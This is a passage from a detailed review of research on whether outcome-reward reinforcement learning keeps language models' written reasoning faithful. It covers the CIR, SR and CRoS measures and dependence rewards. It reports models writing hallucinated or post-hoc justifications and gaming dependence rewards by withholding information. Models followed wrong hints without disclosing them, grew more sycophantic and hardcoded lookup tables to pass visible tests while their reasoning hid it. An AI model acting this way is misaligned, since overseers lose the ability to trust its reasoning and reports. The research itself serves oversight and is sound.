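Reinforcement made the model more accurate, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. The final CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so on nearly half the tasks the answer hardly depended on the reasoning by the end of training. The final values are more informative than the number of declines, because a drop to 0.05 counts as one decline whether CIR started at 0.10 or 0.5.

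Each measure, taken separately, held steady or rose on more than half of the tasks, and results clearly improved on some of the mathematical ones. On a geometry task, for instance, the trained model began to write out the slopes and equations of lines, then compute where the lines meet. The paper's title fits these mixed results, since it states only that outcome rewards offer no guarantee.

When the reasoning deteriorated, it usually became generic. One task gives a grid of numbers and a list of operations, such as mirroring the grid or deleting a row. As the model got better at this task, its reasoning shrank to a restatement of the operations, without the intermediate grids. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between the cells, it wrote only that the player needs to solve the puzzle to find the correct numbers. The reasoning was even more generic in a Llama model of similar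 size, which wrote "reasoning process here", the placeholder in its instructions.

This resembles the collapse at Meta, which may have happened partly because GRPO averages each update over the tokens of an output. Yu and colleagues repeated five tasks with Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops this averaging, and the reasoning was just as uninformative, so the averaging is probably not the main cause here.

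The model's starting point mattered more. Tasks with a low CIR before training tended to have a low CIR afterwards (rank correlation 0.40), and the link was stronger for SR (0.62). Reinforcement can only select among outputs the model already produces, so it has little to select if hardly any of them contain useful reasoning.

### Training the model to answer at once

If the reasoning on a task does nothing, a model trained without it should do equally well. Yu and colleagues tested this by training separate models that had to answer immediately after the question, with every other setting unchanged.

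On tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than those that answered directly. On tasks where at least one of the scores ended high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. This comparison is a different kind of evidence supporting the CIR scores, because it doesn't involve cutting or editing text.

It also suggests why the reward failed to preserve the reasoning. By Wen and colleagues' formula, GRPO favours one way of answering over another in proportion to the difference in their success rates. Where direct answers succeed as often as worked ones, that difference is about zero, so training does not favour outputs whose answers come from the working. This failure differs from guessing the majority label in content moderation, because the model has learned a real skill. However, it applies that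 skill inside the network, and its answer does not depend on the written reasoning.

Large gains in accuracy went with better reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks. The change in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in SR, but only 0.17 with the change in CIR, which could easily be chance.

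The 50-point mark is only a rough boundary. The team ran one experiment outside the puzzle library, on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Accuracy rose by 45 points, from 0.11 to 0.56. CIR still more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR rose from 0.23 to 0.42.

The team published one of the MATH solutions as an example of how the reasoning became clearer and more detailed. The problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The region is a square standing on one corner, with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). It multiplied half the base of 6 by the height of 1.5 and also got 4.5.

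Two of those corners lie outside the region, and the shape is wrong. Two mistakes may have cancelled out by chance, or the model may have already been likely to answer 4.5 and produced a triangle to match. Either way, a reader could recover the answer from the text, so the solution would probably get an SR of 1, and a reward for the answer would reinforce it in full. Higher scores on these measures therefore don't rule out an invented justification.

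### From 2 to 512 expert examples

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model had failed to reason on some tasks because it produced suitable reasoning too rarely for reinforcement to strengthen it. To test this, they took eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, including grid rotation, small sudokus, futoshiki and counting the ones in a binary number. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote step-by-step solutions. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions, then applied the same reinforcement as before.

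The table gives approximate scores at the end of reinforcement.

| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without any expert examples. With the larger sets it kept improving and finished between roughly 0.5 and 0.63.

The examples contained o3-mini's reasoning but not its final answers, in order to teach the model a way of reasoning about the task instead of teaching it the task directly. If the examples had included the answers, the model could have learned to go straight from the question to the answer, the habit the experiment was meant to break. It would also have been harder to attribute a gain in accuracy to the reasoning.

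This separation is incomplete because a worked solution normally ends with its result. In a grid puzzle, the last grid in the reasoning is the answer. The model therefore still saw many answers, though always as the outcome of written steps. Testing whether the steps matter more than the answers would require a comparison with models trained on answers alone.

The rise in SR is partly due to the instructions, which asked o3-mini for reasoning that a verifier could follow to the same answer. That is nearly a definition of sufficiency, so a model that imitates o3-mini's examples should score well. But imitation does not explain why both scores kept rising during reinforcement, when the reward again depended only on the answer. Without expert examples, the same reward had lowered both scores.

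Sets of only two and eight solutions raised SR from below 0.1 to nearly 0.5. Two solutions can hardly teach a model to solve sudokus, so these examples probably showed the model what kind of text to write, such as intermediate grids instead of a plan. CIR needed more examples, perhaps because an answer can depend on intermediate steps only if the model carries them out well enough for them to be useful.

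These results complicate the explanation that the low-scoring tasks did not require reasoning. The model could reach an accuracy of 0.3 on the eight tasks without useful reasoning, but it could do much better once it had learned to write some. Ordinary reinforcement had therefore failed to produce a large gain in accuracy, and had also let the explanations get worse. On these tasks, writing useful explanations also earned the model more reward for correct answers, but it needed examples to start writing them.

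At Meta, supervised examples also gave the reasoning a coherent structure, but factual errors increased. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether each step was true, so they could have missed a similar increase. They found that the supervised models wrote concrete steps and explicit calculations more often, but GPT-4o-mini, which judged this, checked only whether such steps were present.

### Adding the two scores to the reward

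Expert solutions are not always available, so the team also tried rewarding the two properties directly. The reward for each output was one of these sums:

reward = outcome + α × SR

reward = outcome + β × CIR

The outcome is the usual score between 0 and 1, computed by the puzzle's own rule. To save computing time, the team measured CIR at ten points in the reasoning instead of at every token. Weights of 1.0 for both α and β gave the best balance.

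With α = 1, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning earns as much as a right answer without it. Suppose a group of four outputs contains one of each combination, with rewards of 2 for right and sufficient, 1 for right and insufficient, 1 for wrong and sufficient, and 0 for wrong and insufficient. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. An answer-only reward would have given both right answers an advantage of +1. In this group, the new reward no longer reinforces a right answer with insufficient reasoning, but it also no longer discourages a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning.

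In the reported runs, both scores rose and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. Three further runs with the CIR reward, at a weight of 0.8, also matched the ordinary reward's final accuracy, although they improved more slowly at first. The team did not repeat the SR runs because calling the verifier so often was expensive. Neither reward reliably helped the model find correct answers on tasks where it began with almost none.

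A rise in a score that the model is trained to maximise proves little, as with the rubric at Meta. The evidence here is somewhat better, because rewarding CIR generally raised SR too, and rewarding SR generally raised CIR, even though training on one score did not directly reward the other. However, the two scores are not fully independent. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.70 with CIR and 0.59 with SR, so some of the shared improvement could come from writing more.

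SR also has a loophole. If the reasoning begins by repeating the question, the verifier receives the question in both conditions and will probably give the same reply twice. "We need the total number of legs of three cows, four hens and two spiders" would be enough, even with no working. Yu and colleagues therefore evaluated the trained models with a stricter version, SR−, which also removes any paraphrase of the question before the verifier receives the text. The gains remained, so repeating the question does not explain all of them. However, SR− was not used as a training reward, and this check does not show what longer or more intensive training against SR would produce.

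The published examples are uneven. After training with the SR reward, the model worked through some grid puzzles one operation at a time, but for a sudoku it still wrote only that it could deduce the missing numbers from the rules. Another task asks how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained with the CIR reward produced two long lists of numbers, beginning with 992 and 845, and answered 557. Those numbers could not have come from the puzzle. The model trained with the SR reward calculated that two arrangements would each take ten swaps, then answered −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps".

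Such reasoning is concrete, and the answer may well depend on it, but it is still hallucinated. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, which appeared at the ICML conference, says in its plain-language summary that its two fixes "restore trustworthy reasoning". The experiments support only the narrower claim that the fixes raised two useful scores, neither of which measures whether the reasoning is true. Even the gain in dependence may be fragile, because a different team, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), later found in *CRoS* that the CIR reward led another model to write much shorter and less informative reasoning.

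### Larger models and harder questions

The Stanford study used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and every task except the MATH experiment was a computer-generated puzzle. The 1.5B model ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7B model's SR generally improved, but its CIR stayed close to zero on some tasks. The team did not test expert examples on the 7B model because it was already fairly accurate.

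In much larger models, whether the answer depends on the reasoning seems to depend mainly on how difficult the question is. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity at each point in the reasoning. A separate language model read the text so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict the answer far earlier than the separate model could find it in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged in R1's internal activity and in its text at almost the same rate, though GPT-OSS still showed a moderate gap.

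A model's size and a problem's difficulty have opposite effects on how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues compared R1 with smaller models trained to imitate it and found that, on the same general-knowledge questions, probes could predict the answer earlier in larger models. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks. A larger model might therefore solve more of the 40 puzzles without using its written reasoning, though it might also rely on that reasoning for problems that the small models could not attempt.

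*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) argues that tests of dependence partly measure whether a model can answer without reasoning. A low CIR on an easy puzzle may therefore be a sign of competence. The low score still matters to anyone using the explanation to check the model, because the explanation contains little evidence of how the model reached its answer.

*Correlation or Causation* (2025) found nearly the reverse of the Stanford findings. It compared the causal structure of several kinds of model and found a stronger link from reasoning to answer in those trained by reinforcement with verifiable rewards. Models that had learned only by imitating another model's reasoning showed no such improvement. The two studies conflict less over imitation than they seem to, since Yu and colleagues always followed their expert examples with reinforcement.

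A different test helps explain why results vary so much between tasks. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning to something false, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On the hard set's multi-step arithmetic, changing only numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases. The model followed its written reasoning more closely on sets of questions where it was less accurate.

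The eight low-scoring puzzle tasks do not fit that pattern. They were hard for Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy was only about 0.3, yet its answers hardly depended on what it wrote. The likely reason is that Jia and Mu included only questions that the model had already solved with at least three written steps. Difficulty makes a model rely on its written steps only if it can write helpful ones, and Qwen2.5-3B could not do that on these puzzles until it had seen some examples.

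## Rewarding dependence on the reasoning, and how that reward is gamed

Small Qwen models came to depend more on their written reasoning when Qinan Yu and colleagues added the CIR score to the reward. Xiao Yu and colleagues, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, added the same score when training Google's Gemma-3-4B. The model's reasoning ended up less informative than under the answer-only reward, and about a sixth as long. Xiao Yu's group argues that the usual tests of dependence are prone to this kind of gaming when used as rewards, and proposes a test, CRoS, that keeps every step of the reasoning and changes only the order.

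### Withholding information to raise the score

CIR and early answering, the older test it builds on, cut the reasoning short. Another test from Lanham and colleagues, called adding mistakes, puts an error into one step and lets the model continue from there.

Xiao Yu and colleagues object that both kinds of edit change the information available to the model. If the answer changes, the model may have been following the argument, or it may only have reacted to a missing or false fact. This criticism of the tests is debatable, since an answer that changes when a fact is removed does depend on that fact. The objection is stronger against the rewards, because a model can raise its score by writing worse reasoning.

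The early-answering reward is based on the answers a model gives after only the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its reasoning steps. The bonus is the share of these early answers that differ from the final one. Suppose a model solves a problem in five steps and has the answer after three. Its early answers differ at 0%, 20% and 40% and match at 60% and 80%, so the bonus is 0.6. Another model might write nothing useful and pick at random from ten possible answers. Its early answers differ from the final one about 90% of the time, so if the final guess happens to be correct, it earns a bonus of about 0.9 on average.

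Guessing does not raise CIR, because a guess is as probable before the reasoning as after it. A model can raise CIR more easily by keeping the answer open until the end. The reward cuts the trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, so a trace scores very well if it contains nothing helpful before its last tenth. If the reward is instead based on adding mistakes to the trace, a model that notices and corrects the inserted error will keep its answer and lose the bonus, so the reward discourages checking.

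The team also inserted a single sentence revealing the answer at different positions in otherwise unchanged reasoning. Across these positions, the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the adding-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54, and the CRoS score only from 0.07 to 0.12. The narrow CRoS range is weaker support than it looks because the scores have different scales. The highest CRoS score was about 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 1.5 times for adding mistakes. The early-answering score should also vary with position, since the model no longer needs the rest of the text once it has read the answer.

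### What the rewards did to Gemma's reasoning

The effects of training are better evidence. The team trained Gemma-3-4B with GRPO on two kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym: counting people's friends and colleagues, and filling in a grid to match given sums. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0.2 for the format, and the dependence rewards were added only when the answer was right. The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which steps were informative.

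| Added reward | Average length (tokens) | Median length (tokens) | Informative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (answer only) | 1,890 | 972 | 52% |
| Early answering | 350 | 286 | 41% |
| CIR | 316 | 264 | 31% |
| CRoS | 1,762 | 822 | 54% |

A few very long outputs inflate the averages, but the median trace was still more than three times as long under the answer-only reward as under CIR. Only 30% of the CIR model's traces explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% for CRoS.

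Under the adding-mistakes reward, traces averaged 754 tokens and the model explored less. In Countdown, a puzzle where the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers, 80% of steps contained a calculation under the answer-only reward, compared with 31% under adding mistakes. Words such as "wait" or "actually" appeared in 18% and 12% of traces, respectively. Counting such words is a crude measure of self-correction, and shorter traces have less room for them, but the drop in calculations is hard to explain by length alone.

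### Scoring the order of the steps

CRoS treats each line of the reasoning as a step, shuffles the lines twice, and checks how much less likely the original answer becomes:

score = log P(answer after the original steps) − average log P(answer after the reordered steps)

For answers of several tokens, log P is averaged over the tokens. The program accepts a shuffle only if enough pairs of lines switch order. In a five-line trace, for example, at least four of the ten pairs must switch.

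Suppose two outputs give the right answer, 36, to the earlier question about the legs of three cows, four hens and two spiders. One writes separate sums, ending with "20 + 16 = 36". The other keeps a running total that starts at 0 and rises to 12 with the cows, 20 with the hens and 36 with the spiders. If a shuffle puts the step about the hens last, the running total seems to end at 20. The probabilities of the answer 36 might be as follows.

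| Output | Original order | First shuffle | Second shuffle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sums | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Running total | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

With natural logarithms, the second score is −0.105 − (−0.799 − 1.204)/2 = 0.90. The two solutions are equally sound, and a model could have relied on either. The running total scores ten times as high because its lines make less sense out of order.

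The reward ranks the right answers to each question by these scores and gives them evenly spaced bonuses from −0.3 to +0.3, rather than using the scores directly. If four of eight outputs are right and all eight have the proper format, the right ones get rewards of 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, and the wrong ones get 0.2. GRPO then gives the right answers advantages of about +0.38, +0.76, +1.14 and +1.53, whereas with an answer-only reward each would have an advantage of +1.

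The ranking matters most on easy questions. If all eight outputs are right, the ranking spreads their advantages from −1.53 to +1.53, where they would otherwise all be zero. Its weight of 0.3 doesn't shrink this range, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Training on such a question therefore depends entirely on how sensitive the traces are to order, even if their scores hardly differ.

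A more basic limitation is that CRoS computes the probabilities with a frozen copy of the original model. This prevents the model being trained from raising its score by becoming less confident, but it also means that CRoS measures whether the original model would need the steps in that order. The trained model might choose its answer without using the steps, write an order-dependent derivation afterwards, and still get the same score.

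### Reasoning that works in any order

A model can also depend on its reasoning without depending on the order of the lines. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled the lines of reasoning from three large open models and made each model answer immediately. Shuffling changed accuracy on the 2025 AIME by at most one percentage point, although accuracy with no reasoning was only 0% to 4%. On programming problems, shuffling lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points.

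The AIME traces probably stated the answer somewhere, so the models only had to find it. When Chen and colleagues blanked out the digits, accuracy fell to zero. A model can therefore have a low reordering score and still rely completely on the text, though this result does not show that the models could have *produced* the reasoning in any order.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found that models differ greatly in how often altering their reasoning changes their answers to school arithmetic problems. Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open model, solved 2% of the problems without reasoning and 96% with it, yet shuffling the sentences in its reasoning changed the answer only 1.5% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, shuffling changed the answer 84% of the time. Deleting one sentence changed the answer 1.4% of the time for Kimi-K2.5 and 87.5% for o4-mini, so a test based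 on single deletions would also miss how much Kimi-K2.5 depends on its written reasoning.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the order in which two Qwen3 models wrote their steps was, on average, no more faithful than other orders that preserved the same logical links. CRoS shuffles steps at random, so only some of its reorderings break those links.

### More right answers, but no sounder on average

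Xiao Yu and colleagues tested the trained models on five kinds of logic puzzle and number game that were not in the training data. CRoS reached 46.8% accuracy, compared with 41.8% for the answer-only reward, 43.0% for adding mistakes and 34.2% for CIR. Adding mistakes reduced exploration but not accuracy on new tasks.

CRoS's lead is less secure than it appears from those figures, which come from 100 questions per task. With 500 per task, accuracy at the same difficulty was 44.9% for CRoS and 43.6% for the answer-only reward, so the gap shrank from 5.0 points to 1.3. CRoS also led at three of the four other difficulty levels. On new examples of the two training tasks, accuracy was 34.5% with both rewards.

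Whether the reasoning itself improved is a separate question. The team had a language model check the reasoning behind each answer, as Wen and colleagues had done in mathematics. With one attempt per question, 19.4% of the CRoS outputs had both a right answer and sound reasoning, against 18.8% for the answer-only reward and 15.3% for the untrained model. The paper counts this as better reasoning, but dividing by the share of right answers gives a different picture:

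| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound reasoning | Sound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.0% | 15.3% | 42% |
| Answer-only reward | 44.2% | 18.8% | 43% |
| CRoS | 45.8% | 19.4% | 42% |

CRoS produced a larger number of sound solutions only because it got more answers right. The judge still rejected the reasoning behind more than half of those right answers. With the larger Gemma-3-12B, the share of right answers with sound reasoning was 51% for CRoS, 46% for the answer-only reward and 54% for adding mistakes.

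### More hints disclosed, more hints followed

The largest gain was in disclosure. The team added hints pointing to a wrong answer and looked at cases where a model that had answered correctly without the hint switched to the hinted answer. The model trained with CRoS acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of these cases, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model, 18.8% for the answer-only model and 10.7% for the CIR model. Under a stricter rule that required an explicit mention of the hint's source, the rates were 26.0% for CRoS and 13.3% for the answer-only reward.

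In one example, the task was to find the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, and the attached data listed a wrong answer, 0.24609375. The model trained with "adding mistakes" wrote out the right multiplication, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, but gave the wrong answer as its result. The CRoS model correctly calculated 0.234375, wrote that the attached data suggested a different answer, and then gave the wrong one.

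A reader could catch the error in the CRoS model's response, but the model still got the question wrong. CRoS in fact had the highest rate of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a suggestion, of all the models compared. Its rate was 21.8%, against 13.9% for the answer-only reward and 10.6% for the untrained model. If these rates are the share of questions on which a model adopted the hinted answer, a rough calculation for 1,000 questions is:

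| Model | Hints followed | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 106 | 21 | 85 |
| Answer-only reward | 139 | 26 | 113 |
| CRoS | 218 | 74 | 144 |

CRoS disclosed a larger share of the hints it followed, but it followed so many more that the number it left undisclosed also rose. That number was calculated by multiplying averages over four kinds of hint, so the exact figures may be off. Still, the result suggests that the acknowledgment rate should be read together with how many hints were followed.

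CRoS also made the model less likely to decline. On three tests built around questions a model should refuse to answer, CRoS had the lowest refusal rate on two (64.9% against 68.7% for the answer-only reward, and 4.0% against 7.6%), and CIR had the lowest on the third. Xiao Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning is more likely to give whatever answer appears in that reasoning, including a hinted one or one it should not have attempted. They think this may be an inherent drawback of rewarding dependence.

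Basu and Chakraborty observed a similar pattern in finished models, where those whose answers depended more on individual sentences of their reasoning were also more sycophantic. Other differences between the models could explain the association, but the finding makes it less likely that the earlier pattern was an accident of one training run. The two nevertheless propose rewarding answers that change when a reasoning step is removed, which is open to the same objection as early answering.

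### Why the CIR reward did better elsewhere

The two studies of CIR disagree more about the text than about accuracy. Qinan Yu and colleagues tested their models on the kinds of puzzle used in training and found that the CIR reward left final accuracy about the same. In the later study, accuracy on the two training tasks was only 2 points lower with CIR than with the answer-only reward. The large loss appeared on unseen tasks, which the earlier study did not test.

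The models' starting points also differed. Many of the Qwen traces were a sentence or two of generic text, and often stayed that way under the answer-only reward. A model with so little to cut probably has to write more before its answer can depend on the text. Gemma's traces averaged 1,331 tokens before training, and its limit was 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024, so it had much more useful material to remove. The same reward could therefore lengthen one model's reasoning and shorten the other's. One drawback for Qwen was that both the CIR and SR rewards made the wording of its traces less varied than supervised training had, even as concrete steps became more common.

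Differences in the reward also contributed. Qinan Yu and colleagues added CIR to the reward of every output, right or wrong, whereas the Gemma experiments added it only to right ones. The Gemma experiments also used an untrained copy of Gemma-3-4B as the SR verifier instead of GPT-4o-mini, which may have made SR a less reliable reward.

The ranking step, which the main comparison used only for CRoS, had a large effect. Averaged over the five difficulty levels of the unseen tasks, CRoS without ranking reached 34.5%, below the 38.0% of the answer-only reward. Ranking raised CRoS to 39.8% at the same weight and to 41.3% at the lower weight of 0.3. CIR with the same ranking and the lower weight reached only 34.1%, so the shuffling also mattered.

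But CIR did not always do badly on new tasks. Training only on the number grids gave an accuracy on the unseen tasks of 43.4% with CIR, 39.2% with the answer-only reward and 45.0% with CRoS. In the main experiment, adding SR to CIR raised the average length back from 316 tokens to 1,376, but accuracy rose only to 38.2%. The safest conclusion is that CIR can be gamed, and that whether a model does so depends on what it writes at the start and which tasks it trains on.

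### Changing the update instead of the reward

A reward for dependence gives the model a score to exploit. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, avoid this by leaving the reward alone and changing how training updates the weights. They tried four ways of weakening the direct path from prompt to answer, which bypasses the written reasoning:

- The update mask stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt while the program computes the update.
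- The gradient mask lets the answer attend to the prompt as usual but blocks the training signal along that path.
- The CoT gradient counts only contributions from the reasoning tokens when working out how to change the weights.
- FACT distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, in a direction chosen to do the most harm, so that the model learns not to rely on it.

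One experiment trained Gemma-3-1B on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the hint, usually without mentioning it. All four changes to training made the hinted number appear in the reasoning much more often. By itself, this is weak evidence that the model was disclosing its use of the hint, because a made-up calculation ending in the hinted number would also count. Jia and colleagues therefore altered the number in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary training, altering the prompt had the larger effect. With the two masks and the CoT gradient, altering the reasoning had about as much effect as altering the prompt, or more.

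In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing visible tests. With every method, they learned to write a lookup table of expected outputs, even though the prompt in a published example prohibited this. They passed nearly all of the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed the table and described generic debugging instead. With the CoT gradient, the update mask or FACT, the table often appeared in the reasoning before the answer, but the gradient mask did not help in this experiment.

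These methods therefore made reward hacking easier to see without making it less common. The same was true of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics without hints. It followed wrong hints as often after training with the CoT gradient as after ordinary training, but the hinted value appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time. Its accuracy without hints did not fall. The team could not run the two masks at this scale because their memory use grows with the square of the text's length.

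Jia and colleagues also compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the reasoning changed the answer probabilities less in Qwen3-8B, so a reward based on that change would have favoured the model that acknowledged the hint less often.

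### A bonus for reasoning that mostly rewarded silence

A dependence reward can also fail without making the reasoning any shorter. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up at a given moment in a group conversation or stay silent. Silence is right about 87% of the time. Their reward was

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

where "correct" is 1 for the right decision and 0 otherwise, and "dependence" is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision. A right decision therefore earns 1.3 if it depends on the full reasoning and 1 if it does not.

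The bonus did not measurably improve performance. The F1 score, averaged equally over speaking and silence, was 0.536 before reinforcement fine-tuning, 0.520 after training for accuracy alone, and 0.549 and 0.500 with two versions of the bonus.

The likely reason is that any disturbance to the reasoning changes this model's decisions. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of them, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Filler did little harm in the image experiments because those models could judge a picture directly. Qwen3-8B has no comparable skill here, and without its reasoning it spoke on 98.9% of the occasions when it should have stayed silent.

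Nearly all the decisions that changed after the cut went from silence to speaking. A correct decision to speak could hardly ever earn the bonus, because the model would also have spoken after the cut. The bonus went mostly to correct decisions to stay silent, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

Mendi and Bent measure the effect of the content by subtracting the share of decisions that change after the cut from the share that change with filler. Before reinforcement the difference was 0.126. They then trained three models with each reward, varying only the random seed:

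| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 |
| With the dependence bonus | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 |

All six runs performed worse than the untrained model. The bonus may have prevented some of the loss, but the difference between the two rewards' average results was smaller than the variation between seeds under a single reward. Xiao Yu and colleagues report no repeated runs for CRoS, so their smaller differences in accuracy could also be due to variation between seeds.

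The experiment was also a hard test for any bonus because, in the original setup, all the outputs in about 15 of every 16 groups earned the same reward, which left GRPO almost nothing to learn from. The bonus may also have had little to fix. A probe of the untrained model's internal activity could barely predict the decision better than the conversation's wording allowed until three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but by the end it was almost always right. Mendi and Bent suggest basing the reward on a comparison with filler, so that a model would earn nothing for merely needing some text, whatever it says, but they have not trained a model that way.

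## What the supervised examples before reinforcement must contain

Supervised examples can shape a model's reasoning without giving it a score to exploit. Qinan Yu and colleagues found that even a few expert solutions made a model's answers depend more on its reasoning. In a study at Meta, however, supervised training came with more factual errors. Neither study compared different kinds of examples. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, after studying which models stop learning anything useful when the reward is poor.

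### Three ways to weaken the reward

They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, science and two kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym. The reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. For each model they kept only problems that it solved at least once, but not every time, in sixteen attempts. They then weakened the training in three ways:

- With scarce data, the model trained on only eight problems.
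- With wrong labels, the team replaced the correct answer to some of the problems with the wrong answer that the model itself gave most often.
- With majority voting, there was no answer key. The model answered each problem sixteen times, and the most common answer counted as right.

The wrong labels were harder to overcome than random errors would be, because the model already tended to produce them, but most models tolerated 30% wrong labels. The Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with 70% wrong, while the Llama models got worse when 50% or more were wrong.

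Majority voting helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematics pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps, because identical answers always match the majority. In one published example, asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer, which earned the full reward. This is the reverse of a hallucinated rationale, since the reasoning was sound and the answer was unrelated to it. The model also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel.

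Kmainasi and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained their best model further by majority vote on 2,000 unlabelled memes per language. On the English memes, which are labelled either hateful or not, the model drifted towards the more common label, and the share of hateful memes it caught fell from 72.9% to 64.4%. On the Arabic memes, which have four possible labels, the F1 averaged over the labels rose slightly, from 0.597 to 0.612.

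### Reaching full reward too quickly

Rahman and colleagues say the reward saturates when its average over the training problems first reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. The table shows when each model reached that point with eight training problems, and how many percentage points it had gained by then on problems it had not trained on.

| Model | Saturation step, mathematics | Gain on MATH-500 | Saturation step, science | Gain on SCP-Hard |
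|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 268 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 161 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 61 | 1.8 |

(The paper's appendix gives 42.6 instead of 32.1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.) Llama reached full reward fastest and generalized least. None of the models improved much after their reward saturated. More data helped Llama, which needed at least 512 problems to make meaningful progress. The Qwen models did about as well on mathematics with eight problems as with 2,048.

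Llama probably memorised the answers. Each training step repeated the eight problems to fill a batch of 64 and sampled eight responses to each entry, so the model answered every problem 64 times per step, or about 3,500 times by step 55. In Wen and colleagues' formula, memorising an answer raises β, the chance of a right answer after incorrect reasoning, until it equals α, the chance after correct reasoning. GRPO then no longer favours correct reasoning. The runs with wrong labels also suggest memorisation. On mathematics, Llama's training reward followed almost the same curve however many labels were wrong, so the model learned false answers about as easily as true ones.

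The comparison between the two families is not entirely fair. The Llama models had already been instruction-tuned, while the Qwen models were base models and may have gained partly by learning to present their answers properly. MATH-500 is also a poor test for Qwen because Qwen2.5-Math-7B has probably seen many of the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it can reproduce the rest exactly for more than half of them. Rahman and colleagues treat the two families as stand-ins for strong and weak pretraining in a subject. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on the puzzles support this reading, since its mathematics pretraining had prepared it less well for them and it also saturated fairly early, at step 150.

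### Varied outputs and unsupported answers

A model might stop learning because it keeps producing the same few solutions. To test this, Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o sort sixteen responses to each problem into groups that used the same strategy. Llama's responses turned out to be *more* varied than Qwen's. The score they used was

diversity = (e^H − 1) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of groups and H is the entropy of the way the responses divide among them. This mainly measures how evenly the responses are spread. Sixteen responses split equally between two strategies score 1, while thirteen responses with one strategy and three with a different strategy each score only 0.33, although that makes four strategies. Llama may therefore have spread its responses more evenly without having more ideas.

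The team then had OpenAI's o3 judge whether the reasoning in each response led to the answer given. It rated the support as full, partial or none, regardless of whether the answer was correct. On mathematics, the reasoning fully supported a much smaller share of Llama's correct answers than of Qwen's. Llama often wrote a solution that reached no answer, or a different one, and then gave the correct answer.

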